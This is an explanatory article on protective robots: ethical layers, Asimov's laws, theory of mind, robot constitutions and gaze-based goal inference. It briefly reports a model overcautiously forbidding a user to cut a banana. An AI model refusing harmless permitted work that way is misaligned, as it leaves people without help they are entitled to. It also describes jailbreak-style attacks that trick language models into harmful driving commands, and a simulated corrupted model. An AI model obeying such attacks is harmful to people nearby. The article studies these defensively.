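# Robots that model human goals to prevent harm: ethical layers and theory of mind

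## How a robot could see harm coming

Engineers have built a few robots that protect people from accidents that don't involve the robot. When a person walks towards a hazard, the robot estimates where the person is going, predicts what will happen if it does nothing, and moves to prevent the harm. This work belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to give machines rules of right conduct. It also draws on psychology, because predicting harm to a person usually requires predicting what the person will do. The design uses theory of mind, which is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states such as goals, beliefs and desires. It also uses an ethical layer, a separate part of the control software that checks possible actions against ethical rules before the robot executes them.

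### The test scene

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, built a small version of the whole chain with two robots and no person. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes an arena of 3 by 2.5 m and two NAO robots, small walking humanoids made by Aldebaran. The blue robot carried the ethical layer, and the red one was a proxy human, standing in for the person. Two small tables marked fixed places, A and B. In each trial the experimenters designated one place as dangerous in the software, though neither table could hurt anything.

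Four overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second using reflective beads on clip-on helmets, and similar beads identified the tables. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier account of the same experiments, adds that the tracking data went to a desktop computer, which controlled the robots over wifi. The robot therefore did not have to find the proxy human with its own sensors.

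The proxy human moved at up to about 0.03 m/s and the robot at up to about 0.08 m/s. Vanderelst and Winfield slowed the proxy human to give the robot more room to intercept it. At those speeds, the proxy human needed about 100 seconds to cover 3 m and the robot a little under 40. The ethical layer ran roughly once a second. In that time the proxy human moved about 3 cm, whereas a real person at an ordinary walking pace would cover more than a metre.

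Collision detection stopped either robot when it came within 0.5 m of the other or of its own goal. The robot could not grab the proxy human or push it aside, so its only means of rescue was to stand in the way and trigger the proxy human's own collision detection.

At the start of a trial, both robots went to set positions and received a default goal. The proxy human could then speak an order, either "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", and the robot's speech recognition replaced its current goal with the one in the order. Both robots turned their heads towards their goals as they walked.

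Suppose the proxy human sets off for A, the dangerous table, while the robot is on its way to B. To help, the robot must do five things. First, it must perceive the proxy human's position, speed and the direction it is facing. Second, it must infer the proxy human's goal, which in these trials means picking the table closest to the line of gaze. Third, it must predict how the proxy human's walk would end for each move the robot could make. Fourth, it must evaluate and rank those outcomes. Finally, it must intervene, which here means giving up its walk to B and heading for a point on the proxy human's path.

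Inferring the goal is the step that a simpler safety device would omit. Vanderelst and Winfield justify it with the example of a person running down a corridor carrying a package. Nothing she is doing is dangerous yet. But if she is going to room 221, and opening its door is dangerous, a robot that has inferred her destination can act before she opens it.

### Goals, beliefs and preferences

Psychologists had studied this sort of inference for decades before roboticists took it up. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) traces the systematic study of theory of mind from David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 work on primates to later research on children. In the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave. A second character moves the object, and the experimenter asks where the first character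 will look for it on returning. A child who names the old place has attributed to the first character a belief that the child knows is false.

A protective robot can attribute goals and preferences to a person as well as beliefs, and the differences matter a good deal. Consider a woman who is walking towards a dangerous table. Her goal is to reach the table. Her belief is what she takes to be true, perhaps that the table is harmless. Her preference is how she ranks the possible outcomes, and she may prefer reaching the table at some risk to staying away from it. Her goal is enough to predict roughly where she will be in ten seconds, but not to tell whether she is making a mistake. A robot that blocks her way is probably doing what she would want if she thinks the table is safe, but if she knows about the danger and has decided to go anyway, it is stopping her from doing what she chose.

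Children acquire these attributions in stages. *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (Scassellati, 2002) introduced roboticists to two models of this development, one by Alan Leslie and one by Simon Baron-Cohen. In Leslie's model, a system that deals with agents and their goals begins to emerge at about 6 months, and its most common sign is attention to eye gaze. A second system, for beliefs, shows its first signs between 18 and 24 months and is complete at around 48 months. In Baron-Cohen's model, one mechanism interprets self-propelled motion in terms of goals ("she wants to go over there") and another detects the direction of the eyes. A mechanism for shared attention, which develops between 9 and 18 months, connects the two, so that the child can treat where someone looks as evidence of their goal. Beliefs come last in this model too. If either model is roughly right, goal attribution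 can exist without belief attribution, and an engineer may reasonably build a robot that attributes goals but not beliefs.

In the NAO experiments, the robot infers the proxy human's goal and uses a preference that the programmers wrote in beforehand, that the proxy human likes its orders to be followed. Its model of the proxy human does not include beliefs. Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, reviewed seven robot architectures, and their table misleadingly lists this one as handling false beliefs, apparently because it uses simulation to predict the other agent. Predicting where an agent will walk is different from representing its false beliefs, and none of the four experiments tested whether the robot could do the latter.

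*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports trials of a variant in which the robot called out "danger!" and listened for a reply. If the proxy human answered that it had understood, the robot changed its model of the proxy human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. The reply is a crude yes-or-no substitute for knowing whether the person is aware of the danger, but it makes the intervention depend on something other than the goal.

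### Reasoning about a person or simulating one

There are two main accounts of how people understand one another. According to theory theory, an observer applies rules about how minds and behaviour work. Some of these rules may be innate and others learned, and together they form a kind of folk psychology. According to simulation theory, the observer doesn't need these rules. She imagines herself in the other person's place, uses her own mental processes to work out how she would respond, and takes the result as her prediction.

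The two accounts lead to different programs. A robot of the first kind might contain the rule that a walker who faces a table goes straight to it at a steady speed. It would apply this rule to the walker's position, speed and direction to predict a path. A robot of the second kind would start a copy of its own controller from the walker's position, give it the walker's supposed goal, and record what the copy does. If the controller can steer around a chair, the predicted path will go around the chair too, without a separate rule about chairs. This method relies on the like-me assumption, that a person will plan and move as the robot would in the same position. A rule can also be wrong about people, but it doesn't require them to resemble the robot.

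Winfield says he took up simulation because he could build it, not because he preferred it on principle. Roboticists already tested their controllers in simulators such as Webots and Player-Stage. An internal simulation runs a similar program inside the robot, using a model of the robot, the person and their surroundings to predict the result of an action. Vanderelst and Winfield also favour simulation because it can make correct predictions in situations the robot has never met, although it needs more computing power than storing which outcome followed which action.

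Simulation was also attractive for theoretical reasons. Earlier designs for ethical robots mostly used logic to verify whether a proposed action satisfied a set of ethical constraints. In their 2017 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield appeal instead to the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that thinking reuses the processes of perceiving and acting without carrying the action out. The experiments also draw on the similarly named simulation theory of mind, which concerns understanding others rather than thought in general.

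The NAO robot simulates the person less than the vocabulary suggests. Winfield classes his ethical robots as hybrids because the robot predicts itself with a model of its own controller but predicts the proxy human with a simple rule of motion. Although the robot runs that rule inside a simulator, the rule is still a theory of behaviour in the sense of the first account. Winfield adds that he and his colleagues did not design the experiments to solve artificial theory of mind and only saw the connection afterwards. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about which account is true of human beings, but they do show that a robot can act usefully with a very simple model of someone else.

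The ideas developed over about a dozen years. In 2002 Scassellati proposed building a theory of mind into a humanoid robot, starting with the early skills of infants. His robot Cog, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could find faces and eyes, but following a gaze to its object was still only planned when he first presented the work in 2000. From 2008 Ronald Arkin, who worked on military robots, argued for a governor, a separate component that checks behaviour against ethical constraints before the robot acts. In 2014 Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu gave a small wheeled robot a consequence engine, Winfield's name for an internal simulation that helps a robot choose its actions. The robot intercepted proxy humans on their way to danger.

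Jung believes theory of mind has since become the dominant paradigm for social interaction in robotics, and he thinks it will reach a plateau. He argues that people mostly make sense of one another by responding and adjusting as they go, without first working out what is in the other person's mind.

### Three levels of control

A robot that can predict harm still needs a way to change what it is about to do. This involves its controller, the software that turns goals into movements. Controllers differ greatly in detail, but Vanderelst and Winfield map most of them onto three levels, which they illustrate with a delivery robot. The top level is a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The controller translates the goal into tasks, like following the corridor and opening the door, and then translates each task into actions that the motors can perform, such as raising an arm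 and turning a wrist joint. Each level down is more concrete and covers a shorter time. Some simple robots have only the equivalent of the lowest level.

The levels matter because harm may not be apparent from the goal alone. Delivering a package to room 221 seems harmless, but it could involve opening a door into somebody standing behind it. A simulator that contains a model of the controller can work out in advance which tasks and movements the goal would require, and predict what they would lead to. The ethical layer, which Vanderelst and Winfield add as a fourth part beside the other three, can then judge the goal by its consequences.

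In the arena, the check operated on goals. The behavioural alternatives, the actions the robot considers before choosing, were places to walk to. When the ethical layer intervened, it replaced the robot's current target with another.

### Implicit and explicit ethics

A machine can prevent harm without an ethical layer. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into its fixed responses. His examples include the cockpit device that warns a pilot of approaching ground and the cash machine that limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what should be done, and reasonably resolve conflicts between its principles. Moor places two other kinds of agent, one on either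 side of these. Ethical impact agents merely have effects that matter ethically, as a watch does if it helps its owner to be on time. Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The NAO robot has features of both middle kinds. It and the proxy human both stop automatically at 0.5 m, which is implicit ethics. Its comparison of alternatives under a set of ranked rules is closer to explicit ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield aimed to build an explicitly ethical robot, which they define as one that can both choose and justify actions that prevent harm. They implemented only the ability to choose. Their 2016 design includes a module that would explain to a person why the robot had blocked her way, but they did not implement it, and the experiments produced only detailed logs for the researchers to inspect. Moor's own definition is even harder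 for the robot to meet, because it handles only one narrow kind of situation.

For the rules themselves they turned to fiction. Isaac Asimov's stories contain three laws of robotics, in strict order of priority:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must carry out the orders that people give it, unless doing so would break the First Law.
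3. It must preserve itself, so far as the first two laws allow.

Vanderelst and Winfield give the laws no special moral status and doubt that they would suit many practical applications, if any. They chose the laws because, unlike a general doctrine such as utilitarianism, the laws are directly about robots and their dealings with people. The ranking is also well suited to testing, because each priority implies a situation in which the robot should do one thing rather than another. They ran four experiments, all with the same code.

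| Experiment | Proxy human | Order to the robot | Dangerous table | Robot's default goal | What the laws require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stands still | None | B | B | Go to A and stay safe |
| 2 | Stands still | Go to B | B | B | Obey, despite the danger |
| 3 | Walks to A | None | A | B | Stop the proxy human, even at some risk to itself |
| 4 | Walks to A | Go to B | A | B | Stop the proxy human first, then obey |

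Critics have pointed out that Asimov's laws can conflict. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work on machine ethics in medicine, rejected them for that reason and proposed four duties whose order may change from case to case. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that one could reorder the laws in the same way. That is fair, but reordering them would give up the fixed ranking that made them so convenient to test.

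Moor argues that the First Law, taken seriously, might oblige robots to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and that a robot assistant might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk. The problem comes from the clause about inaction, which requires a robot to respond to every risk a person runs. Without that clause, a robot would only have to keep its own movements safe, and would need to consider where people were going only if their paths crossed its own. The laws don't set a level below which a risk is too small to act on, so the programmers had to supply one.

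## What an ethical layer is

An ethical layer is defined by its place in a robot's software and by what it can do. It receives behavioural alternatives before the robot executes any of them, predicts the outcome of each one, and evaluates the outcomes against its rules. It then blocks an alternative or enforces one, making the robot do it in place of whatever it was doing. In the NAO robot, the layer holds Asimov's laws and the thresholds that the laws leave out, but an engineer could fill it with quite different rules.

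To protect people, an ethical layer must be able to make the robot act as well as block its actions. Suppose the robot is walking to table B, which is safe, while the proxy human heads for table A, which isn't. The robot's own plan is fine. If the layer could only block actions, the robot would stop and the proxy human would carry on to A.

### Four modules and a loop

The fullest design is in Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint, where the layer has four modules. The generation module adds behavioural alternatives to those the robot controller proposes. For example, a factory robot's task of carrying parts gives it no reason to approach a worker who is nearing a dangerous machine, but the generation module would always include that option. Vanderelst and Winfield think generating alternatives is easier than it sounds, because most robots can do so few things. The wheeled robot of 2014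 just listed places it could drive to. Listing the options gets harder as a robot gains joints and tools, because the possible movements multiply.

The prediction module predicts the outcome of each alternative, which this robot does by internal simulation. The evaluation module gives each predicted outcome either a number, which lets the layer rank the alternatives, or a yes or no, which only separates the admissible alternatives from the rest. The interpretation module would explain the robot's decisions to people, but Vanderelst and Winfield did not implement it.

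A feedback loop runs from the evaluation module back to the generation module. Suppose the robot is about to deliver a package to room 221 and predicts that the door will hit someone standing behind it. The evaluation module rejects the plan. If it also rejects every other plan on the list, it can use the loop to request more. The generation module can then use the predicted collision to generate a plan that avoids it, such as warning the person before opening the door. Without the loop, it could use only the robot's current sensor readings. Vanderelst and Winfield expected the loop to matter most in robots with too many possible actions to list.

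However, the loop, like the interpretation module, has no role in their account of the code. In every cycle, the generation module listed table A, table B and, if the proxy human was moving, three equally spaced points along its predicted path.

### Mistakes from outside the layer

In the 2017 journal version, Vanderelst and Winfield gave the layer fewer tasks. The robot controller now infers the proxy human's goal and generates the alternatives, and the layer only simulates and evaluates them. The experiments are the same, so the robot presumably behaved no differently, but mistakes in inferring the goal or generating alternatives now count as the controller's rather than the layer's.

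If the proxy human walks towards A, the dangerous table, with its head turned towards B, the robot controller takes B to be the human's goal. It draws a straight path to B and places the three interception points along it. The ethical layer then simulates the proxy human walking to B and finds that it will be safe whatever the robot does. The layer therefore does not intervene, and the proxy human reaches A, even though the layer has worked correctly. In the 2016 design the outcome would be just as bad, but the fault would be inside the layer, so anyone checking the layer would have to look for it.

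The controller also discards any point that the robot can't reach before the proxy human does. In one trial of the rescue experiment, this left the layer with four of the five alternatives. If the controller had misjudged either robot's speed, it might have discarded the only point that would have worked. A checker can only choose among the options it receives, so one that ranks them will return the highest-ranked option even if all of them are bad.

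A discrepancy between the two papers shows how easily this could happen. The robot considers interception points only if the tracking data show the proxy human is moving. The preprint gives the threshold for movement as 0.05 m/s, which is faster than the proxy human's top speed of about 0.03 m/s, so the robot would never have tried to intercept it. The journal version gives 0.005 m/s, and the earlier figure is probably a typo, but the same error in the code would have prevented every rescue without changing the ethical rules.

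Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list partly by analogy with people. They cite work by Maël Donoso, Anne Collins and Etienne Koechlin, who got the best fit from a model of human reasoning in which people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time. A short list also lets the robot decide quickly. But two or three options are enough only if they include good ones, and in people that depends on experience the robot doesn't have.

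### Other ways to keep a robot safe

Collision avoidance is simpler than an ethical layer and runs underneath it. The NAO's ethical layer relies on collision avoidance to make the proxy human stop, but collision avoidance would never send a robot across a room to help someone.

Control engineers also use safety filters, which change a robot's commands before it executes them, as little as necessary to keep it within set limits, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from people. Some filters predict the robot's motion a short way ahead. But a robot standing still in a corner is within all its limits, so the filter has nothing to correct, even if somebody is walking into danger.

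Vanderelst and Winfield took the idea of adding a fourth layer from Arkin, who studied his ethical governor in simulation for robots that might use lethal force. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe this early kind of layer as a moderator, which can veto what the other layers suggest. A veto suits an armed robot because holding fire is usually an acceptable fallback. It is a poor fit for a rescue robot, because a moderator can evaluate an interception only if the controller proposes one, and nothing about running an errand would lead the controller to do so.

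Logic-based systems try to derive from stated rules and facts whether an action is permissible. Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues programmed a NAO robot to play a guard attacked by a prisoner of war. The robot has a goal of defending itself and an obligation not to retaliate, and its designers use a formal logic of obligations and beliefs to detect the conflict. They want to build this reasoning into the robot's operating system, where it could also block the installation of two modules whose aims would clash. Michael and Susan Anderson's GenEth instead learns an ethical principle from cases that ethicists have judged, and can then use that principle to explain its decisions.

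Bremner and colleagues point out that GenEth has no simulator, so it can only react to the current situation. More generally, proving that an action is permissible requires premises about what the action will do. Most of these systems take those premises from known features of the situation, whereas an ethical layer has to predict the action's effects. The two approaches are compatible. Vanderelst and Winfield offer theirs as an addition to logic, and Bremner and colleagues, who include Winfield, later combined the two.

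### Reasoning about the simulation

Their version has to be proactive, transparent and verifiable. A proactive layer can start an action itself when doing nothing would risk breaking a rule. It is transparent if people can inspect its reasoning, and preferably get an explanation they understand. It is verifiable if someone can prove that its choices respect the rules.

Bremner and colleagues gave the layer a planner to make it proactive. The layer sits between the controller's tasks and its actions, and first simulates only the tasks the controller proposed. If every one of them would leave the proxy human too close to danger, the planner produces three more. One is the earliest point on the proxy human's path that the robot can reach in time, and the others are two equally spaced points further along. The layer simulates these as well and chooses from the whole set. The layer therefore generates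 rescue options itself again, and it regains a simple form of the feedback loop because a bad evaluation triggers the planner.

The wheeled robot's controller didn't need a planner because it proposed every square of a small grid as a possible destination. Bremner and colleagues reject that solution for larger problems because there would be too many options to simulate. They also don't want engineers to rewrite the controller to account for ethics, since that would make the ethical layer harder to test on its own. Their planner follows a rule of thumb written for this arena, and they acknowledge that it doesn't generalise well.

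For transparency, they used belief-desire-intention programming, which is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act for reasons. The program's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, looks for a rule whose condition they satisfy, and carries out that rule.

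If the simulation predicts that the proxy human would end up too near the danger under every available task, the program adds the belief that it needs proactive tasks. That belief triggers a rule that calls the planner. When the new results arrive, another rule compares the tasks in pairs, first by how far each would leave the proxy human from danger. The program then adds the belief that the winning task is the current task, and the robot carries it out. These beliefs are about the robot's own situation. The program doesn't represent what the person believes, and assumes that she doesn't know which objects are dangerous. It doesn't use desires either, because Bremner and colleagues didn't need goals in this part of the software.

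Vanderelst and Winfield's layer combined all its measurements into a single score. This is fast and easy to tune, but it makes it hard to tell why one action beat another. The newer program keeps the measurements separate and records which comparison decided the choice. An ethical black box, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, stores the robots' positions, the alternatives, their measurements, the program's beliefs and the rules it used, all with timestamps.

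Bremner and colleagues repeated the four earlier experiments with two NAOs and reported one representative trial of each. In the rescue trial, according to the log, two interception points would have kept the proxy human far enough from the dangerous object, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. The simulation had misjudged the walking times, so the robot approached the proxy human from the side when it should have been waiting on the path. It still stopped the proxy human because it was replanning about once a second.

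To verify the layer, they ran the decision program through a model checker, which tries every combination of inputs and looks for a choice that breaks a rule. They argue that one can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but nobody can show that it will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person is safe, the program can follow its rules correctly and still let her walk into danger.

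### Is a separate layer worth having?

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that a robot's ethical functions could be spread throughout its controller instead of kept in a separate layer, and that humans probably make ethical decisions with the same mental mechanisms as other decisions. They argue for a separate layer on engineering grounds. The preprint lists five advantages: standardisation, fail-safe operation, verifiability, adaptability and accountability. The journal version repeats only fail-safe operation and verifiability.

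Standardisation would save engineers from designing a new ethical layer for each robot. The general outline seems to carry over from one robot to another. But the layer also contains models of the robot's controller, the person and the surroundings, which take much of the work to build and differ each time. Vanderelst and Winfield's simulation assumes that both robots stop at 0.5 m, and would make wrong predictions for a robot that didn't. The layer also doesn't always connect at the same level, since Vanderelst and Winfield's chose among goals and Bremner and colleagues' among tasks. Neither group moved a finished layer from one kind of robot to another, so this advantage is still mostly unproven.

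Vanderelst and Winfield call the layer a fail-safe, but they mean only that it checks behaviour just before the robot executes it, which can catch a bad plan. In engineering, a fail-safe device leaves things safe when it breaks. In the arena the robot walks towards its existing goal unless the layer overrides it, so if the layer crashed, the robot would carry on unchecked. Making the robot halt in that case would prevent harm that the robot itself might cause, but it wouldn't help a person who was walking into danger, because standing still could also let the person come to harm. The layer would also be a more useful check if it had its own source of information. It used positions from the same overhead cameras as the controller, so if the cameras had confused the two tables, the layer would have approved the mistake.

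Verifiability is the best supported of the five, but it depends on how the programmers write the code. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had earlier tried to verify the wheeled robot's consequence engine by rebuilding it in special-purpose languages and testing it on a five-by-five grid. According to Bremner and colleagues, the resulting model's probabilities were very different from those in the experiments with real robots. Bremner and colleagues concluded that ethical code is difficult to model accurately when it is mixed into a larger program, which is one reason they kept their own decision program separate.

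Verification also requires someone to state what the robot should do. When Vanderelst and Winfield sent two proxy humans towards two dangerous tables, the robot went to the slower proxy, which was further from danger, instead of the one about to reach a table. They hadn't foreseen this, and they present it as a reason to verify such robots. A model checker could have found the behaviour, but only if someone had already specified which human the robot should protect first.

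Adaptability means that one robot could have different layers for different places or users, but an owner who can easily replace the rules can also make them worse. Bremner and colleagues tried a small change. They added a rule that favours a long wait at the interception point when the proxy human is still far from danger, and the robot then intercepted it on its path instead of from the side. To make the rule work in such a small arena, they also had to reduce the distance at which an object counted as dangerous from 1.5 m to 1 m, so the robot stopped the proxy human much closer to the danger than before. Even in a layer with a handful of rules, changing one meant relaxing another.

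The layer can support accountability because it has all the data it used to allow or forbid an action. It could use this data to justify its decisions to the person or to produce a report after an accident. The black box is a step towards the report, but nobody built the module meant to provide the justification. Moving goal inference into the controller also makes the layer's record less useful. After a failed rescue, the layer's data would show that it predicted the proxy human would walk to B, but the reason for that prediction would be in the controller, so an investigator would need the logs of both.

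### Written rules for robots that use language models

In 2009 roboticists said that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Engineers now control some robots with large language models, which take instructions in English, so they can give a robot its rules as text. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a text a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They had a language model write many of the rules. They gave it pictures of homes and offices to which an image generator had added hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table, and it proposed a rule to prevent each possible accident it identified.

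They created the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions, using test questions drawn from these pictures, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. Its validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people judged 1,140 of them. In a typical question, a model is given a scene, a short context and an instruction, and must answer whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, the model must answer whether a robot chef may leave the kitchen with the stove on. The score is the percentage of answers that match the human judgements.

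The best constitution scored 84.3%, averaged over two conditions. In the normal condition, the model simply answered. In the adversarial condition, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution. This was meant to imitate a model that someone had corrupted. All these results are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
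|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, the longest constitution improved on no constitution by only about four points, and a text of two rules did slightly better. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the question, since the researchers asked the model without a constitution whether the instruction was undesirable, which they consider more ambiguous. The long texts are useful in the adversarial condition because they leave a corrupted model less to interpret. For example, a rule against leaving a fenced area means the same to a corrupted model as to a good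 one.

To amend a rule, a language model invents a case in which the rule gives the wrong answer, then rewrites the rule. For instance, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. Amending improved many of the generated constitutions, but ten rounds of it lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested using a second model to check the first, which is closer to what an ethical layer does. They used seven driving situations in which an earlier attack had tricked a language model into giving a harmful command, such as ignoring a stop sign. A separate model received the command and the camera images and had to decide whether to reject the command. With several of the constitutions, it rejected all seven. It also rejected all seven with no constitution, as long as its prompt told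 it to reason step by step and to treat the scene as real. Without those instructions, it rejected five. The experiment therefore supports having a separate checker more than it supports written rules. It was also small, and because every command was harmful, a checker that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. In a live demonstration, the model did refuse something harmless when it forbade a user to cut a banana on the grounds that a banana is fragile.

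They propose to build this check into a "safety brain", a protected subsystem between the robot's main model and its body, but have implemented only the secondary checks. Like an ethical layer, it would examine instructions before the robot carries them out and could block them. When the model finds a violation, it gives a reason, cites the rule and suggests a correction, such as turning off the stove before leaving the kitchen. This would supply some of what the NAO lacked, by doing the interpretation module's job and a little of the generation module's. But the model writes the reason itself, so the reason is weaker evidence of how it reached its verdict than a log of the rules a program actually applied.

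The check doesn't simulate where people and robots will be or rank alternatives. More importantly for a protective robot, it examines instructions, and a robot that stands by while someone gets hurt may not have received any. A constitution can include a rule to look out for hazards, but unless the main model proposes a rescue, the checker has nothing to approve. In this respect the safety brain is more like Arkin's governor than the layer in the NAO. It also depends on shared perception, so if the robot's only information about its cargo is a message describing a cake, the safety brain can't detect that the cargo is a bomb.

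*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the benchmark that tests some of the missing abilities. Its 319 scenarios are based on hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has his grandmother's pill in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting how an action would change the danger, which is the prediction module's function. The top scores were 74% for whether an action would reduce or increase the risk and 66% for how severe the remaining danger would be.

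Jindal and colleagues also showed the models 287 short generated videos of accidents and asked for the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer for 56% of the videos. They used 164 images to test whether the models respected the physical limits of a particular robot, such as how much weight it could lift. The models broke those limits between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones. The models tested date from September 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

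Even a perfect score wouldn't show how a robot handles the results of its own actions, because the models only answer questions. Each action a real robot takes changes the situation it must decide about next. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, therefore calls for tests in which the system acts. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, Google DeepMind introduced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 release in July 2026. *ARC* treats such tests as necessary but insufficient, since they don't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Sermanet and colleagues likewise expect people to edit a constitution for each workplace. For example, a factory might want its robots to freeze whenever anyone comes near, but that rule would make a hospital robot useless.

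## Inferring a person's goal from gaze

Goal inference means using what a robot can observe to estimate which of several possible goals a person is pursuing. The NAO robot relies on the direction of the person's gaze, measured from the eyes or approximated from the orientation of the head.

### The smallest-angle rule

Vanderelst and Winfield's robot infers the proxy human's goal from where the proxy human is looking. It measures the angle between the direction of gaze and a straight line from the proxy human to each candidate goal, then assumes that the proxy human is going to the candidate with the smallest angle. If the gaze is 10 degrees off table A and 35 degrees off table B, the robot infers that the goal is A.

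The rule does not account for how far away the tables are, which way the proxy human is walking, or where it was looking a second earlier. It also has no "neither" option, so if the proxy human faced a wall, with its gaze 120 degrees off A and 125 degrees off B, the robot would still choose A. The rule gives no measure of confidence, so the robot treats angles of 22 and 23 degrees exactly as it treats angles of 10 and 35.

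None of this caused trouble in the arena, because the experimenters had programmed the proxy human to turn its head towards its current goal. Overhead cameras measured the direction of its head, and the robot had a complete list of the possible goals, so the cue was reliable by design. The experiments test safety, since the robot has to keep the proxy human away from danger, but they hardly test its ability to infer a goal from gaze. Testing that would have required the proxy human to look at B occasionally while walking to A.

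### A probability for each goal

Bayes' rule gives a version that can express doubt. The probability of a goal given the gaze is proportional to the probability of the gaze given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal:

P(goal | gaze) ∝ P(gaze | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the goal was before the robot measured the gaze. It might come from an order the robot overheard or from a record of where the person usually goes. The likelihood, P(gaze | goal), describes where people tend to look when they have that goal. A simple assumption is that their gaze scatters around the goal in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the likelihood of a gaze θ degrees off the goal is proportional to exp(−θ² / (2 × 20²)).

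For the gaze in the example, this gives exp(−0.125), or 0.88, for A and exp(−1.53), or 0.22, for B. With equal priors, the probability of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.22), or about 0.80. If the person goes to B four times out of five, B has a prior of 0.8. The gaze is about four times as likely if she is going to A, but B was four times as likely to begin with, so A and B are now about equally likely.

| | Likelihood of the gaze | Probability with equal priors | Probability with a prior of 0.8 for B |
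|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, 10 degrees off | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.505 |
| Table B, 35 degrees off | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.495 |
| Answer of the smallest-angle rule | | A | A |

The smallest-angle rule gives A both times. It is a special case of the probabilistic version in which every goal has the same prior and the same bell curve, so the goal with the smallest angle always has the highest probability. Anyone who uses the rule therefore assumes equal priors, whether or not they mean to.

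The probability of A depends heavily on the spread. With equal priors, the same gaze would make A more than 99% probable if the spread were 10 degrees, but only 59% probable if it were 40 degrees. An engineer would have to estimate the spread from recordings of people, and it has to cover both the wandering of their eyes and the measuring device's error.

The bell curve also gives misleading results when the person is looking at something else. A gaze 90 degrees off A and 115 degrees off B is poor evidence for either table, yet with a spread of 20 degrees the formula gives A a probability of 0.998, because it compares only the two tables and B fits even worse. One remedy is to add a third candidate, "somewhere else", whose likelihood is the same in every direction. With priors of 0.4 for each table and 0.2 for somewhere else, the probability of somewhere else is more than 99% for the sideways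 gaze. For the original gaze, A's probability is still about 0.76.

The robot can also combine several looks by multiplying in a new likelihood each time. In the case where the prior favoured B, a second, independent look in the same direction would raise the probability of A from 0.505 to about 0.81. But a program that treated thirty camera frames of one glance as thirty independent looks would wrongly raise the probability to nearly 1.

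Priors also carry a risk in safety work. People seldom walk up to a dangerous machine, so a prior based on their habits would make the robot slow to infer that someone is doing so. If A had a prior of 0.01, the gaze in the example would raise its probability only to about 0.04. A robot that considered only the most likely goal would ignore the possibility that her goal was A. This is one reason to pass all the probabilities to the component that decides how to act when the goal is uncertain.

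### Why gaze carries information

People usually look at an object before they act on it, because they need visual information to guide the movement. Aronson and Admoni's *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* cites a finding by the vision scientist Mary Hayhoe that people making a sandwich looked at the target in 87% of their reaching movements. People who are walking also turn their heads before they change direction. A robot that can follow gaze may therefore get some warning of a movement before it starts.

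Basili, Huber and colleagues, in *Inferring the goal of an approaching agent*, tested how much seeing a person's gaze helps human observers infer his goal. In a laboratory kitchen in Munich, an observer stood at one of three marked places while a man entered through the door and walked to one of them. The observer pressed one of two mouse buttons as soon as he could tell whether the man was coming to him, so guessing would have been right half the time. Six observers watched 15 approaches with the man's gaze visible and 15 with it hidden by dark glasses and a scarf around his neck.

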